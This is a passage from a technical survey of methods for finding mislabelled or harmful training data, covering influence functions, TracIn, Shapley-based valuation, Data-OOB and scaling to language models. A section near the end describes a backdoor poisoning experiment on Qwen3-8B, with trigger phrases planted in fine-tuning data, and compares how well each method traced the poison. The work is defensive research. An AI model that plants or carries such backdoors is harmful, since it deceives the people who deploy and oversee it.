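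Li and colleagues removed the 10% of images that each method ranked as most harmful, then retrained the ResNet-18 from scratch. Test accuracy rose by 3.20 percentage points when TracIn used the logit, but by only 1.06 when it used the loss. It rose by 2.21 points when LiSSA used the hard margin, though this gain varied by almost a point between runs. Removing images at random lowered accuracy by 1.67 points. Removing only 1% of the images lowered accuracy whichever method chose them, so the smaller differences may be noise.

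### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from mixing self-influence and validation influence. In TracIn's validation influence, unlike its self-influence, help at one checkpoint can cancel harm at another. This may explain why TracIn with the loss had an AUROC of 0.501, about chance level, in the experiment by Li and colleagues, even though more than half of its top 10% were mislabelled. Many of the other mislabelled points must have ranked among the helpful ones, like the outlier in the toy case that TracIn scored as helpful because of its early effect.

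KNN-Shapley's results are hard to compare with the rest because the tests differ in dataset size and pretraining. Its AUROC of 0.760 in the study by Wang, Song and colleagues is almost the same as the 0.759 that Li and colleagues report for LiSSA. But the first test used 1,000 images and an ImageNet-trained network, while the second used 45,000 images and had twice the share of wrong labels. Fine-tuning on so few images gives the gradient methods little information, whereas KNN-Shapley can use features that the network learned in pretraining. Li and colleagues' results don't show how KNN-Shapley would do on 45,000 images. They tested a method that compares features, and it did little better than random, but it didn't directly use the training labels and took its features from the network trained on the mislabelled data. Its AUPRC rose from 0.218 to 0.337 when they added information about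 how badly the model predicted each training label.

The studies also differ in how they chose the wrong labels. Garima and colleagues gave each chosen image the wrong label that a trained model found most plausible, so a cat might become a dog. The other CIFAR-10 tests in the table used random labels, so a cat was equally likely to become a dog or a truck. Random errors are also divided among nine wrong labels. With 20% of labels wrong, each wrong label appears on only about 2% of the cat images, so few other errors support any one of them. Most of the datasets that Jiang and colleagues used have two classes, so all the errors in a class share the same wrong label. None of the six studies compared these methods on real human mistakes.

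The experiments also differ in the number of layers they used. The 2020 result on CIFAR-10 concerns only the last layer, and Li and colleagues also used the final block. Neither experiment tested influence functions on all the parameters of a large network. TracIn has beaten influence functions more often in direct tests on large image sets, but always against versions that used only the final model and either left out most of the layers or relied on noisy estimates. KNN-Shapley has the best results on small datasets with good pretrained features, but none of these six studies compared it with TracIn.

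### Simpler ways to find wrong labels

The simplest alternative is to rank points by their training loss, which takes almost no extra computation because training already calculates it. The loss at the end of training works badly if the network has memorised the mislabelled points, but averaging the loss over earlier epochs avoids much of this problem. The formula for the last layer shows that this average is close to what last-layer TracIn measures. Garima and colleagues compared TracIn with influence functions and representer points, and acknowledged that detectors that don't use influence might also work. Koh and Liang found flipped labels in spam email data faster with self-influence than with training loss, but they used logistic regression, so the result may not hold for deep networks.

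Confident learning, the method behind Cleanlab's label checks, checks each point's label using predictions from models that did not train on that point. A program can get these predictions by splitting the data into fifths and predicting each fifth with a model trained on the other four. The threshold for each class is the average probability the models give that class on points that carry its label. If images labelled "dog" get an average dog probability of 0.8, an image labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.85 is likely mislabelled. None of the six studies includes this method, which is a serious gap because many teams would try it first.

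Data-OOB is the only one of these simpler methods with a direct comparison against KNN-Shapley. It trains many models, each on a random sample of n points drawn with replacement, so that some points appear several times and others not at all. If S_b is the sample for model f_b, the value of point i is

$$v_{\text{oob}}(i) = \frac{\sum_b \mathbb{1}[i \notin S_b] \; \mathbb{1}[f_b(x_i) = y_i]}{\sum_b \mathbb{1}[i \notin S_b]}$$

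A point's score is the share of models trained without it that predict its label correctly. Each model's training sample leaves out about 37% of the data, so with 1,000 models, about 370 are trained without any given point. If 350 of those predict a different label, the point scores about 0.05 and is a strong candidate for inspection.

Data-OOB beat KNN-Shapley on most of the datasets that Jiang and colleagues tested, and it needs no validation set. Like self-influence, it measures how well the rest of the data supports a label, so it can miss errors that many similar points share. Data-OOB trains many models, so it is practical with 1,000 logistic regressions on stored embeddings but not with 1,000 copies of a ResNet-50. Confident learning with five folds takes about four times as much computation as one ordinary training run, unless a team also uses a simple model on embeddings. KNN-Shapley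 can use the same embeddings without any training, so the most useful missing experiment for many teams would compare it with Data-OOB and confident learning on one large dataset with human labelling errors.

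## Whether removing the flagged points improves the model

Deleting the flagged points doesn't guarantee a better model, even when they include most of the wrong labels. It leaves less data to train on, and the flagged points usually include some correct examples. Li and colleagues retrained a network after deleting the worst-scoring images. Accuracy rose when they deleted 10% but fell when they deleted only 1%. Each score also describes a single point, while a clean-up may remove thousands together.

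### Adding up single-point effects

A point's leave-one-out value is calculated with every other point in the training set, so it can change once some of those points are removed. The table shows three small datasets for a model that predicts the mean of its training values. The validation value is 2, and a negative effect means the validation loss falls.

| Training values | Loss before | Points removed | Sum of leave-one-out values | Actual effect |
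|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 10, 10 | 5.12 | both 10s | −6.24 | −5.12 |
| 0, 4, 4 | 0.22 | both 4s | −0.44 | +1.78 |
| −6, 1, 2, 3, 10 | 0 | −6 and 10 | +4.00 | 0 |

With two 10s, the sum of their leave-one-out values predicts a larger fall in loss than is possible, because the loss can't go below zero. With 0, 4 and 4, both 4s look harmful because removing either one gives a perfect prediction of 2, but removing both gives a prediction of 0 and raises the loss to nine times its original value. The −6 and the 10 pull the prediction in opposite directions, so each looks helpful while the other is present. The leave-one-out values in these examples are exact, so a better estimation method would not help.

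Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derived the size of this error for identical points in linear regression. It depends on a point's leverage h, which is how far the model's prediction for that point moves when its label changes by one unit. If the dataset contains c copies of the point, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

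where the effect is the change in a prediction. The ratio is always larger than c. With ten copies and a leverage of 0.09, removing all ten has 91 times the effect of removing one. In the table's first dataset, h is 0.2, and the prediction falls by 1.2 when one 10 goes but by 3.2 when both go. The predicted shift is therefore too small even though the predicted improvement in loss is too large.

Larger experiments suggest the sums are still useful for ranking groups, at least with simple models. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, mostly of similar points, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. The summed influence scores and the results of retraining had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 to 0.99, although the predicted effects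 were often far off in size. Part of that correlation may come from the hundredfold range of group sizes, since larger groups tend to have larger effects.

The sums usually underestimated the effect of removal, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. Those are the groups an engineer wants to delete when cleaning data, so the engineer can't treat the sum as a cautious estimate of how much a clean-up will help.

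The agreement is much weaker for some neural networks. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, chose groups of very similar points and tested six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9. Summed influence correlated strongly with retraining on MNIST, but the correlation was near zero on the harder combinations. Summed TracIn scores did about as well.

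Their correction keeps the curvature of the validation loss, which the standard formula ignores. If δ is the predicted shift in the parameters after removing the group S, and H_val is the Hessian of the validation loss, the estimated effect is

$$\sum_{i \in S} v_{\text{inf}}(i) + \frac{1}{2} \delta^\top H_{\text{val}} \, \delta$$

The extra term includes a contribution from every pair of points in the group. This contribution is positive when the two points shift the model in similar directions, so the term reduces the benefit predicted for removing many similar points. For the two 10s, influence functions predict a shift of −1.92 and a change in loss of −6.14. The extra term adds 1.84, giving −4.30, which is somewhat closer to the true −5.12. For the two 4s, the corrected estimate of −0.20 still has the wrong sign, because removing two thirds of a dataset is too large a change for this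 kind of approximation. The correction improved the correlation in all six retraining tests, by up to 0.67.

The correction also made a large difference when Heo and colleagues chose 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000 to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model's average score over seven tasks was 57.31 when trained on the examples with the highest individual influence, 63.00 on random examples and 66.85 on examples chosen by the corrected method. The highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so a training set made up of them lacks variety. This matters more for choosing the best 5% of a dataset than for deleting the worst 5%, because the data left after a small deletion is still varied.

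Another remedy is to remove the worst point, retrain the model, score the remaining points again and repeat. In the dataset with two 4s, this process would stop after the first removal, because the prediction would already be perfect. Hu and colleagues compared rescoring with scoring all the points once, on tasks that included regression and a small neural network for MNIST. They were looking for the group whose removal would change a prediction most, and rescoring found more influential groups at every size they tried. But rescoring can't undo a bad first choice, and retraining after every deletion takes too much computation for a large network. Removing points in a few batches and rescoring between them would take much less.

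They also question the linear datamodeling score. Because it adds up individual scores, it may rate methods that fit this additive assumption higher than methods that describe the data better.

### When Shapley values do no better than chance

Shapley values don't solve this problem. They average a point's contribution over many subsets, but the result is still a single number for each point, which can't show which other points it duplicates. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three data sources. Suppose the validation set has three equal parts, and a model predicts a part correctly only if its training data covers that part.

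| Sources kept | Accuracy if each source covers a different part | Accuracy if sources 1 and 2 both cover the same two parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |

Every source has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both situations, so someone who sees only the values can't know whether keeping sources 1 and 3 is better than keeping sources 1 and 2.

The general proof works the same way. A dataset of n points has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, each with its own performance, but only n Shapley values. For any set of Shapley values and any two different subsets, we can construct two situations that both produce those values, one in which the first subset performs better and one in which the second does. A rule that uses only these values to choose between the subsets therefore does no better than random guessing in the worst case. The result also covers leave-one-out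 and Banzhaf values.

Real models and datasets are easier than the worst case, and the paper identifies two conditions under which selecting points by Shapley value works well. The first is that the dataset contains good and bad points, and replacing a bad point with a good one never lowers performance, whatever else is in the training set. Every good point then scores at least as high as every bad one, so keeping the top k points is optimal when k is the number of good points. The second is that each point has a fixed weight and performance depends only on the total weight, never falling as the total rises. Keeping the top k points is then optimal for every k.

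Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the mixed-quality case with logistic regression, comparing each set of points with the highest Shapley values to 50,000 random subsets of the same size. On datasets without added errors, the chosen points were at best slightly better than an average random subset, and sometimes worse. After the researchers flipped a large share of the labels, the chosen points matched or beat the best of the random subsets. They measured performance on the same validation set they had used to calculate the values, which probably favours the Shapley method.

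Data cleaning is therefore close to the situation in which Shapley values work best. Continuing down the ranking after removing most of the errors is risky, because the differences between the remaining scores may be a poor guide to which points can be removed without making the model worse.

### Choosing points that complement each other

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, keep the Shapley values but combine them differently. Their method, NASH, calculates a separate value for each pair of training point and validation example. If v_q(i) is the value of training point i for predicting example q correctly, NASH looks for the set M of m training points that maximises

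$$-\sum_{q \in V} \exp\Bigl( -\lambda \sum_{i \in M} v_q(i) \Bigr)$$

where V is the validation set and λ is a setting that controls how quickly extra support for the same example loses its worth. NASH starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the point that raises this quantity most.

Suppose sources 1 and 2 cover the same two parts, each part has one validation example, and λ = 1. Sources 1 and 2 each have a value of 0.5 for the two examples in their parts, and source 3 has a value of 1 for the third. NASH chooses source 1 first (source 2 would do equally well). Adding source 2 would then raise the total by 0.48, but adding source 3 raises it by 0.63, so NASH chooses source 3 and the model gets all three examples right.

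NASH assumes that if a training point helps with a validation example in one subset of the training data, it doesn't harm that example in another. On a dataset of wind measurements, this assumption failed in at most 0.16% of the sampled contributions for any training point. NASH adds little computation if the Shapley values already exist. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 training points with 5,000 validation examples took about 53 seconds. KNN-Shapley computes a value for each pair of training point and validation example before averaging, so it supplies the values NASH needs. However, storing these values for ImageNet and 5,000 validation images would take about 26 GB.

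In the main experiments by Tian and colleagues, NASH beat ordinary Shapley selection and random selection at every size. The experiments included logistic regression on datasets with 200 training points and fine-tuning of two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B, on a few thousand examples. For the language models, NASH also beat influence functions and TracIn. Ordinary Shapley selection improved when they added wrong labels, as the theory predicts, but NASH stayed ahead. NASH has not been tried at the scale of ImageNet, where even approximate Shapley values for the real network would take far too much computation.

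### Deleting correct but rare examples

An unusual example with a correct label can look much like an error. Feldman and Zhang, in their 2020 paper *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much a model's prediction for a training point depends on that point being in the training set:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f_D(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[f_{D \setminus \{i\}}(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here f_D is a model trained on the full dataset, and the probability is over the randomness of training. This score is a form of self-influence that uses accuracy instead of loss. A photograph of a cat labelled "truck" can score close to 1, but so can a correctly labelled photograph of a cat in a very unusual pose.

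Feldman and Zhang then retrained networks without the most memorised images. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of images at random did. Many of the memorised images were evidently useful, probably because the test set contained similar rare cases. Automatically deleting the points with the highest self-influence can therefore make a model less accurate, especially when the dataset has few wrong labels.

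How dangerous this is depends on how many of the flagged points are errors. Suppose that removing a wrong label gains g on average and removing a rare correct example costs c. Ignoring interactions, deletion helps only if the share of errors among the flagged points is above

$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

If keeping a rare example helps the model three times as much as removing an error, deleting the flagged points improves the model only when more than 75% of them are errors. Deleting everything flagged by a detector with 60% precision would then make the model worse, but the detector would still save a human inspector a great deal of time.

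Validation influence is safer than self-influence if the validation set includes similar rare cases, because their training examples will then score as helpful. Small validation sets often contain no such cases. If one input in a thousand belongs to a rare type, a random validation set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none. Worse performance on rare cases may also barely change overall test accuracy, so it makes sense to check accuracy separately for small groups before and after a clean-up.

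### Smaller effects in larger datasets

Each point matters less as a dataset grows. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, worked out how quickly the Shapley value of a fixed data source shrinks as more sources join it. In the special case where each source is a single training point, the value is approximately

$$v_{\text{shap}}(i) \approx c_i \, \frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}}{n}$$

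where cᵢ measures how the point differs from typical data in ways that affect performance. Adding one point to k others changes the mix of data by about 1/k, and the Shapley value averages this change over all sizes of k. The result falls roughly as (log n)/n. Going from 1,000 points to a million therefore divides the Shapley value by about 520, while the same reasoning suggests that a leave-one-out value would fall about 1,000 times.

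The analysis assumes that performance changes smoothly with the mix of training data, but accuracy on a finite validation set doesn't. The approximation's error also shrinks only slightly faster than the value. If the formula holds, though, all the points' values shrink together, so their true order doesn't change. That order is hard to measure, because random differences between training runs don't necessarily shrink as fast as the values do.

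Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, observed a similar trend in image generators. They built models out of components trained on different parts of the data, so they could remove an image's influence completely by switching off every component trained on it. They then generated the picture again from the same random noise and recorded the largest change they could cause by leaving out any single image, person or artist.

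This largest change shrank steadily across 24 models as the training set grew from 256 to 162,770 images. Actual retraining of 1,282 small models on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits showed the same trend. In a test with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated pictures stayed exactly the same no matter which training image was left out.

A clean-up normally removes more points from a larger dataset, so its total effect need not shrink as the dataset grows. But Dai and Gifford also found that the effect shrank when they removed a fixed 1/96 of the digits and increased the training set from 256 to 8,192 images. The remaining data apparently made up for more of what they had removed. They removed ordinary images and measured changes in generated pictures, so their results don't show how much wrong labels harm a classifier. The results do suggest that engineers with large datasets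 should look for groups of related errors, such as those made by one careless labeller, instead of expecting a visible gain from deleting isolated points.

### Choosing a cutoff

If people check every flagged point, the cutoff depends mainly on their time. At ten seconds per image, one person can inspect 1,000 images in just under three hours. Inspectors can work down the ranking in batches of 100 and stop when a batch contains too few errors to justify the effort. They should also check a random sample from further down, since some methods place another cluster of errors there. A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 30 are wrong, the true rate is probably between 46% and 74%.

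For automatic removal, the simplest cutoff is zero, which deletes every point with a negative value. This is risky because many values are close to zero and their signs may be noise. Another option is to split the values into two clusters, as *OpenDataVal* does, but this produces two clusters even when the dataset is clean. A histogram and a short manual inspection can show whether the lower cluster contains low-quality data.

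Retraining is the most direct test. An engineer can remove the worst 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of points and train a model on each remaining dataset. Each result needs two comparisons:

- A model trained after removing the same number of random points shows whether the ranking contains useful information.
- A model trained on all the data shows whether removing anything was worthwhile.

Removing the points a ranking flags can easily produce a better model than removing points at random, but a worse one than removing nothing. All the models compared should use the same settings and number of training steps, because otherwise a smaller dataset also means less training.

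Several runs per cutoff are necessary when the gains are small. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.19 points, which is too large to confirm a gain of 0.2. Eighteen runs of each model would reduce the error to 0.1. The best of several noisy results usually looks better than it really is, and engineers can avoid this bias by choosing the cutoff on one set of trusted examples and measuring the final gain on another.

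### Removing or relabelling

Correcting a wrong label keeps an input that deletion would throw away. If a dataset has ten photographs of wolves and six are labelled "dog", deleting the six leaves the model four wolves to learn from, while relabelling them gives it all ten. This matters most for rare classes and systematic mistakes, where the errors may make up much of the available data.

Influence functions can estimate the effect of relabelling too, by treating it as removing the old version of a point and adding the new one. The estimated change in validation loss is

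$$\frac{1}{n} \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \bigl( \nabla L(x_i, y_{\text{old}}, \hat\theta) - \nabla L(x_i, y_{\text{new}}, \hat\theta) \bigr)$$

Suppose the 10 in the original toy dataset of 1, 2, 3 and 10 was a typo for 1. The gradient is −6 with the label 10 and 3 with the label 1, so the formula predicts that the correction changes the model's prediction by −9/4, from 4 to 1.75. This is exact because relabelling doesn't change the number of points.

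Once a classifier has memorised a wrong label y, its predicted probabilities p nearly match that label, so p − y is close to zero and the estimated effect of deleting the point is tiny. In the relabelling formula, p cancels out, leaving the difference between the old and new labels, which is as large for a memorised point as for any other. Relabelling scores could therefore reveal memorised errors that deletion scores miss, but someone has to supply the new label or try several.

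Someone who has inspected a point and found the right label can correct it with almost no extra work, so there is little reason to delete it. Automatic relabelling is riskier. In a nearest-neighbour vote between two classes, a correct new label adds a vote for the right class, an incorrect one adds a vote for the wrong class, and deletion adds neither, so relabelling beats deletion only if more than half of the new labels are right. A model that replaces labels with its own predictions is most likely to be wrong on rare examples, where it would turn correct labels into errors.

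Deletion is still the better choice for corrupted inputs, planted examples and images that don't belong to any class. For uncertain cases, engineers can keep the point but give it less weight in the training loss, which limits the harm if the label is wrong and preserves some of the benefit if it is right.

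## Scoring the training data of language models

Most of the experiments so far used classifiers, whose training points have labels that a person can check. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so its training data has no separate labels. A harmful document could be garbled text, or a fluent answer that teaches the model something false. Influence functions and TracIn still apply, but they need changes to handle such large models, and the evidence that they find bad data is more mixed than for classifiers.

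### What changes at this scale

For a model with 7 billion parameters, a single gradient takes up 28 GB at 4 bytes per number, so storing the gradients of a million documents would take 28 petabytes.

Language models also train on each pretraining document only a few times, while an image classifier might train on each image 90 times. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pretraining data of OLMo 3 7B, a model from the nonprofit Ai2, contains about 3.87 billion documents counting repeats, but only 1.26 billion different ones, so the model trained on each about three times on average. Removing one document changes the model so little that retraining could hardly measure the effect, and TracIn has only a few training steps to add up for each document.

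Self-influence is also harder to interpret. A document that the model predicts badly may contain errors, but it may also be a poem, a table of figures or a text in a rare language. Engineers therefore usually measure influence on a behaviour they care about, using a number that represents it. For a model that answers chemistry questions wrongly, this number could be the loss on a set of correct answers or the logit of one answer token.

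Outsiders can score pretraining data only if the developer has published it. Matlin and colleagues chose OLMo 3 for this reason, according to Ai2's *olmo capability tracing*.

### Working with fewer parameters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the compute and memory needed to fine-tune a large model. It freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to the frozen one. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, but LoRA at rank 16 trains only 131,072 numbers. An influence method can score the fine-tuning data using only the gradients of these numbers without losing information, because the other weights never change.

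DataInf, which Kwon, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, is an influence function designed for LoRA. It replaces the Hessian with an average of products of gradients, adds damping, and then swaps the order of averaging and inverting:

$$\Bigl( \frac{1}{n} \sum_j g_j g_j^\top + \lambda I \Bigr)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_j \bigl( g_j g_j^\top + \lambda I \bigr)^{-1}$$

Here g_j is the gradient of training point j. Each matrix on the right has a simple exact inverse, so DataInf needs only dot products. Up to a constant factor, the score is

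$$g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_i - \frac{1}{n} \sum_j \frac{(g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_j)(g_j \cdot g_i)}{\lambda + \lVert g_j \rVert^2}$$

The swap can cause a large error. With one parameter, two gradients of 1 and 3, and λ = 1, the true inverse is 1/6, or about 0.17, but DataInf gives 0.3. With a single parameter, the error only rescales the scores, but with many parameters it can change their ranking. Kwon and colleagues show that the possible error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so the method suits LoRA better than full fine-tuning.

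### Compressing the gradients

Other methods keep all the weights but compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers. TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), does this with a random projection and then treats the network as a logistic regression on the compressed gradients. If φ is the compressed gradient of the log-odds of the correct output, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to training point i's own label, the score for validation example q is

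$$v_{\text{trak}}(i) = \phi_q^\top \Bigl( \sum_j \phi_j \phi_j^\top \Bigr)^{-1} \phi_i \, (1 - p_i)$$

The matrix in TRAK is small enough to invert directly. But the last factor in TRAK's score is close to zero for any error the model has memorised, so TRAK can miss such errors.

Random projection is itself expensive for a large model. Compressing the gradient of a 4,096 by 4,096 layer to 4,096 numbers takes a random matrix with 69 billion entries. LoGra, from Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), avoids this by compressing each token's layer inputs and output gradients separately, as Garima and colleagues had suggested for TracIn. If x_t is the layer's input at token t and δ_t is the gradient at its outputs, the compressed gradient is

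$$\sum_t (P_{\text{out}} \, \delta_t)(P_{\text{in}} \, x_t)^\top$$

With 64 numbers for each side, the result also has 4,096 numbers, but the two projection matrices have only about 524,000 entries in total. LoGra then uses the compressed gradients in an ordinary influence function.

TrackStar is designed for pretraining data. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used it to find influential text for a model with 8 billion parameters in a corpus of over 160 billion tokens, without having to sample or pre-filter the text. TrackStar first divides each gradient by the square root of Adam's running average of squared gradients, because the optimiser makes smaller updates where gradients are usually large. It then compresses the gradient, and corrects it with a matrix R that describes how the compressed gradients vary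 across training documents and queries:

$$\phi_i = R^{-1/2} P \, \frac{g_i}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad v(i) = \frac{\phi_q \cdot \phi_i}{\lVert \phi_q \rVert \, \lVert \phi_i \rVert}$$

Correcting for the optimiser makes sense, since Deng and colleagues also found that matching AdamW made scores for GPT-2 and Llama more accurate. Dividing by the gradients' lengths prevents a few documents with huge gradients from topping every ranking, but it also makes self-influence useless, as it did for Grad-Cos.

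EK-FAC approximates the curvature without compressing the gradients. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Full gradients are too large to store, so the researchers had to recompute them for new queries. To reduce the work, they first selected documents that shared words with the query, but this filter can miss influential documents that use different words.

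### Reported costs

The compute figures below come from different hardware and software, so they are only a rough guide. Rosser and Lee, in a post on the Alignment Forum, used EK-FAC to score fine-tuning documents for a version of OLMo 3 7B they had trained with LoRA. Matlin and colleagues applied TrackStar to a sample of pretraining documents for the same model. They also sorted all 1.26 billion documents by topic and format, using classifiers built on a small embedding model, which gives a rough idea of how much compute embedding the whole dataset would take. The LoGra figures are relative to EK-FAC.

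| Method | Model | Data scored | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | Llama 3 8B | 1 billion tokens | Up to 6,500 times the throughput, a fifth of the GPU memory |
| EK-FAC | OLMo 3 7B with LoRA | 25,000 documents | About 2 hours on eight H200 GPUs |
| TrackStar | OLMo 3 7B | 5.68 million documents (10.5 billion tokens) | 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s and H200s; 44 GB of storage |
| Embedding-based classifiers | gte-base | 1.26 billion documents | 10,000 GPU-hours on mixed hardware |

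Calculating the training gradients took more computing time than any other step in TrackStar. Building the correction matrices took 192 GPU-hours, and calculating the query gradients took 20. After that, an ordinary processor could score the stored gradients against any new benchmark. Each document's compressed gradient took up about 8 KB.

At the same rate, scoring all 1.26 billion documents would take about 4.5 million GPU-hours but only 10 TB of storage. That is roughly 25 times the computing time needed to train the model, if each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second. For ImageNet, the equivalent figure was less than 4% of training time. The difference is probably due to software, because at that speed the arithmetic for the 10.5 billion sampled tokens should take only about 300 GPU-hours. Libraries such as Bergson, which Matlin and colleagues used, and *dattri-LLM* (2026)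 may therefore become much faster.

The embedding-based classifiers processed more than 400 times as many documents per GPU-hour as TrackStar did. Nearest-neighbour methods are therefore fast enough to use even on pretraining data, although embeddings that take little compute don't guarantee useful scores.

### Wrong answers, wrong explanations and backdoors

Li and colleagues planted errors in 5,000 school science questions, each with a written explanation and an answer. They gave 500 examples a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation copied from a different question. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA and tested four surrogates: the loss on the whole response, the loss on the explanation, the logit of the answer token, and the answer margin (the gap between that logit and the logit of the strongest alternative).

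Each error was easiest to find with a surrogate that measured the affected part of the response. The answer logit and margin found wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the method, while the explanation loss scored 0.11 to 0.13, barely above the 0.10 expected from random ranking. For mismatched explanations, a simple gradient dot product scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. The loss on the whole response was worse at finding wrong answers than mismatched explanations, probably because it averages over every token, so a one-token answer makes up only a thirtieth of the average in a 30-token response.

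The poisoning attack mentioned earlier also used 5,000 training examples. In 500 of them, a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context with a wrong answer. Another 500 had the trigger in a harmless context with the right answer, so searching for the trigger alone would not separate the poisoned examples from the harmless ones. The backdoor worked on 80.9% of the prompts designed to activate it. For each method, Li and colleagues removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model.

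| Method | AUPRC, response loss | AUPRC, answer logit | Attack success after removal using the answer logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.092 | 0.221 | 79.5% |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.872 | 5.3% |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.193 | 81.1% |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.183 | 81.3% |
| Random | 0.105 | 0.105 | 80.9% |

LESS chooses fine-tuning data using LoRA gradients that are compressed and adjusted for Adam. TracIn did far better than the other methods. Removing the examples it chose reduced attack success almost to the 5.0% that remained after removing all the poison. TracIn found about 420 of the 500 poisoned examples, and the remaining 80 or so were too few to keep the backdoor working. The other three methods found only about 100 each, and the attack kept its full strength with the other 400 still in the data.

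The results on two other models were similar but weaker. On Gemma 2 9B, TracIn's AUPRC was 0.855 with the answer logit and 0.246 with the response loss. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.464 and 0.115, respectively. The backdoor was also weaker on Llama, working on only 49% of prompts.

All of these tests assume that the engineer already knows what the bad behaviour looks like. When Li and colleagues measured influence on the same questions without the trigger, or on the correct answer instead of the harmful one, no surrogate scored above 0.309 with any gradient method. TracIn traced a known backdoor to its source very well, but someone with no example of the trigger could not use it this way.

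### Is highly ranked text relevant?

A planted backdoor is a strong, artificial signal. To test ordinary pretraining text, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models similar to GPT-2 on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed the sentences containing a chosen grammatical pattern or fact and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test questions that the model trained on all the text got right and the second model got wrong, so the removed sentences were probably responsible for the correct answers.

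For each question, they ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version than an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They scored a sample of about 5 million sentences and compared K-FAC, TrackStar and a plain gradient dot product with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. The table gives the highest share of relevant sentences among the top ten.

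| What the relevant sentences contain | Best result | Best gradient method | BM25 compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" patterns | 86% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | K-FAC | About the same |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% | K-FAC | Better (100%) |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | 35% | TrackStar | Worse |
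| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | TrackStar | Worse |

The plain gradient dot product was consistently the weakest of the three gradient methods. Many of the sentences without the target pattern were still related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy".

The results for facts are more worrying for data cleaning. On Wikipedia, only 19% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned only one. Some sentences in both groups were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which made up 22% of the top ten overall. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to dividing by gradient length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. An engineer trying to remove the source of a model's error about Paris would mostly delete sentences that mention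 Paris but are unrelated to the error.

It is also difficult to say what counts as the source of a fact. Removing the sentences that supported the tested facts reduced accuracy on them by less than four percentage points, so the models could often get the answer right from other text. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model with only one random seed, although influence scores vary between training runs. They tested only whether a method finds text that teaches correct behaviour, which may be easier or harder than finding text that does harm.

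### Scores too noisy for single documents

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2025), by Zhe Li, Wei Zhao, Yige Li and Jun Sun, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests. It attributes this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in parameters doesn't necessarily produce a matching change in behaviour. Three of the four researchers also worked on the Qwen3-8B experiments, which suggest that a better surrogate solves part of the third problem. Those experiments don't overturn the earlier result, because the successful method was TracIn, and TRAK, the method closest to an influence function, still did poorly on the backdoor.

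In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) also found that standard influence functions were ineffective at identifying the training records that make a model toxic. They scored individual tokens instead and reduced the effect of the harmful ones during training. Scoring tokens makes sense if a long document contains only a few toxic words, because a score for the whole document also reflects hundreds of harmless ones.

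Matlin and colleagues scored large groups of documents because they found document-level scores too noisy to show which parts of the pretraining data supported a particular ability. They sorted documents by 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 groups, and averaged the scores of up to 10,000 documents in each. If the errors are independent, averaging 10,000 scores makes the random error 100 times smaller.

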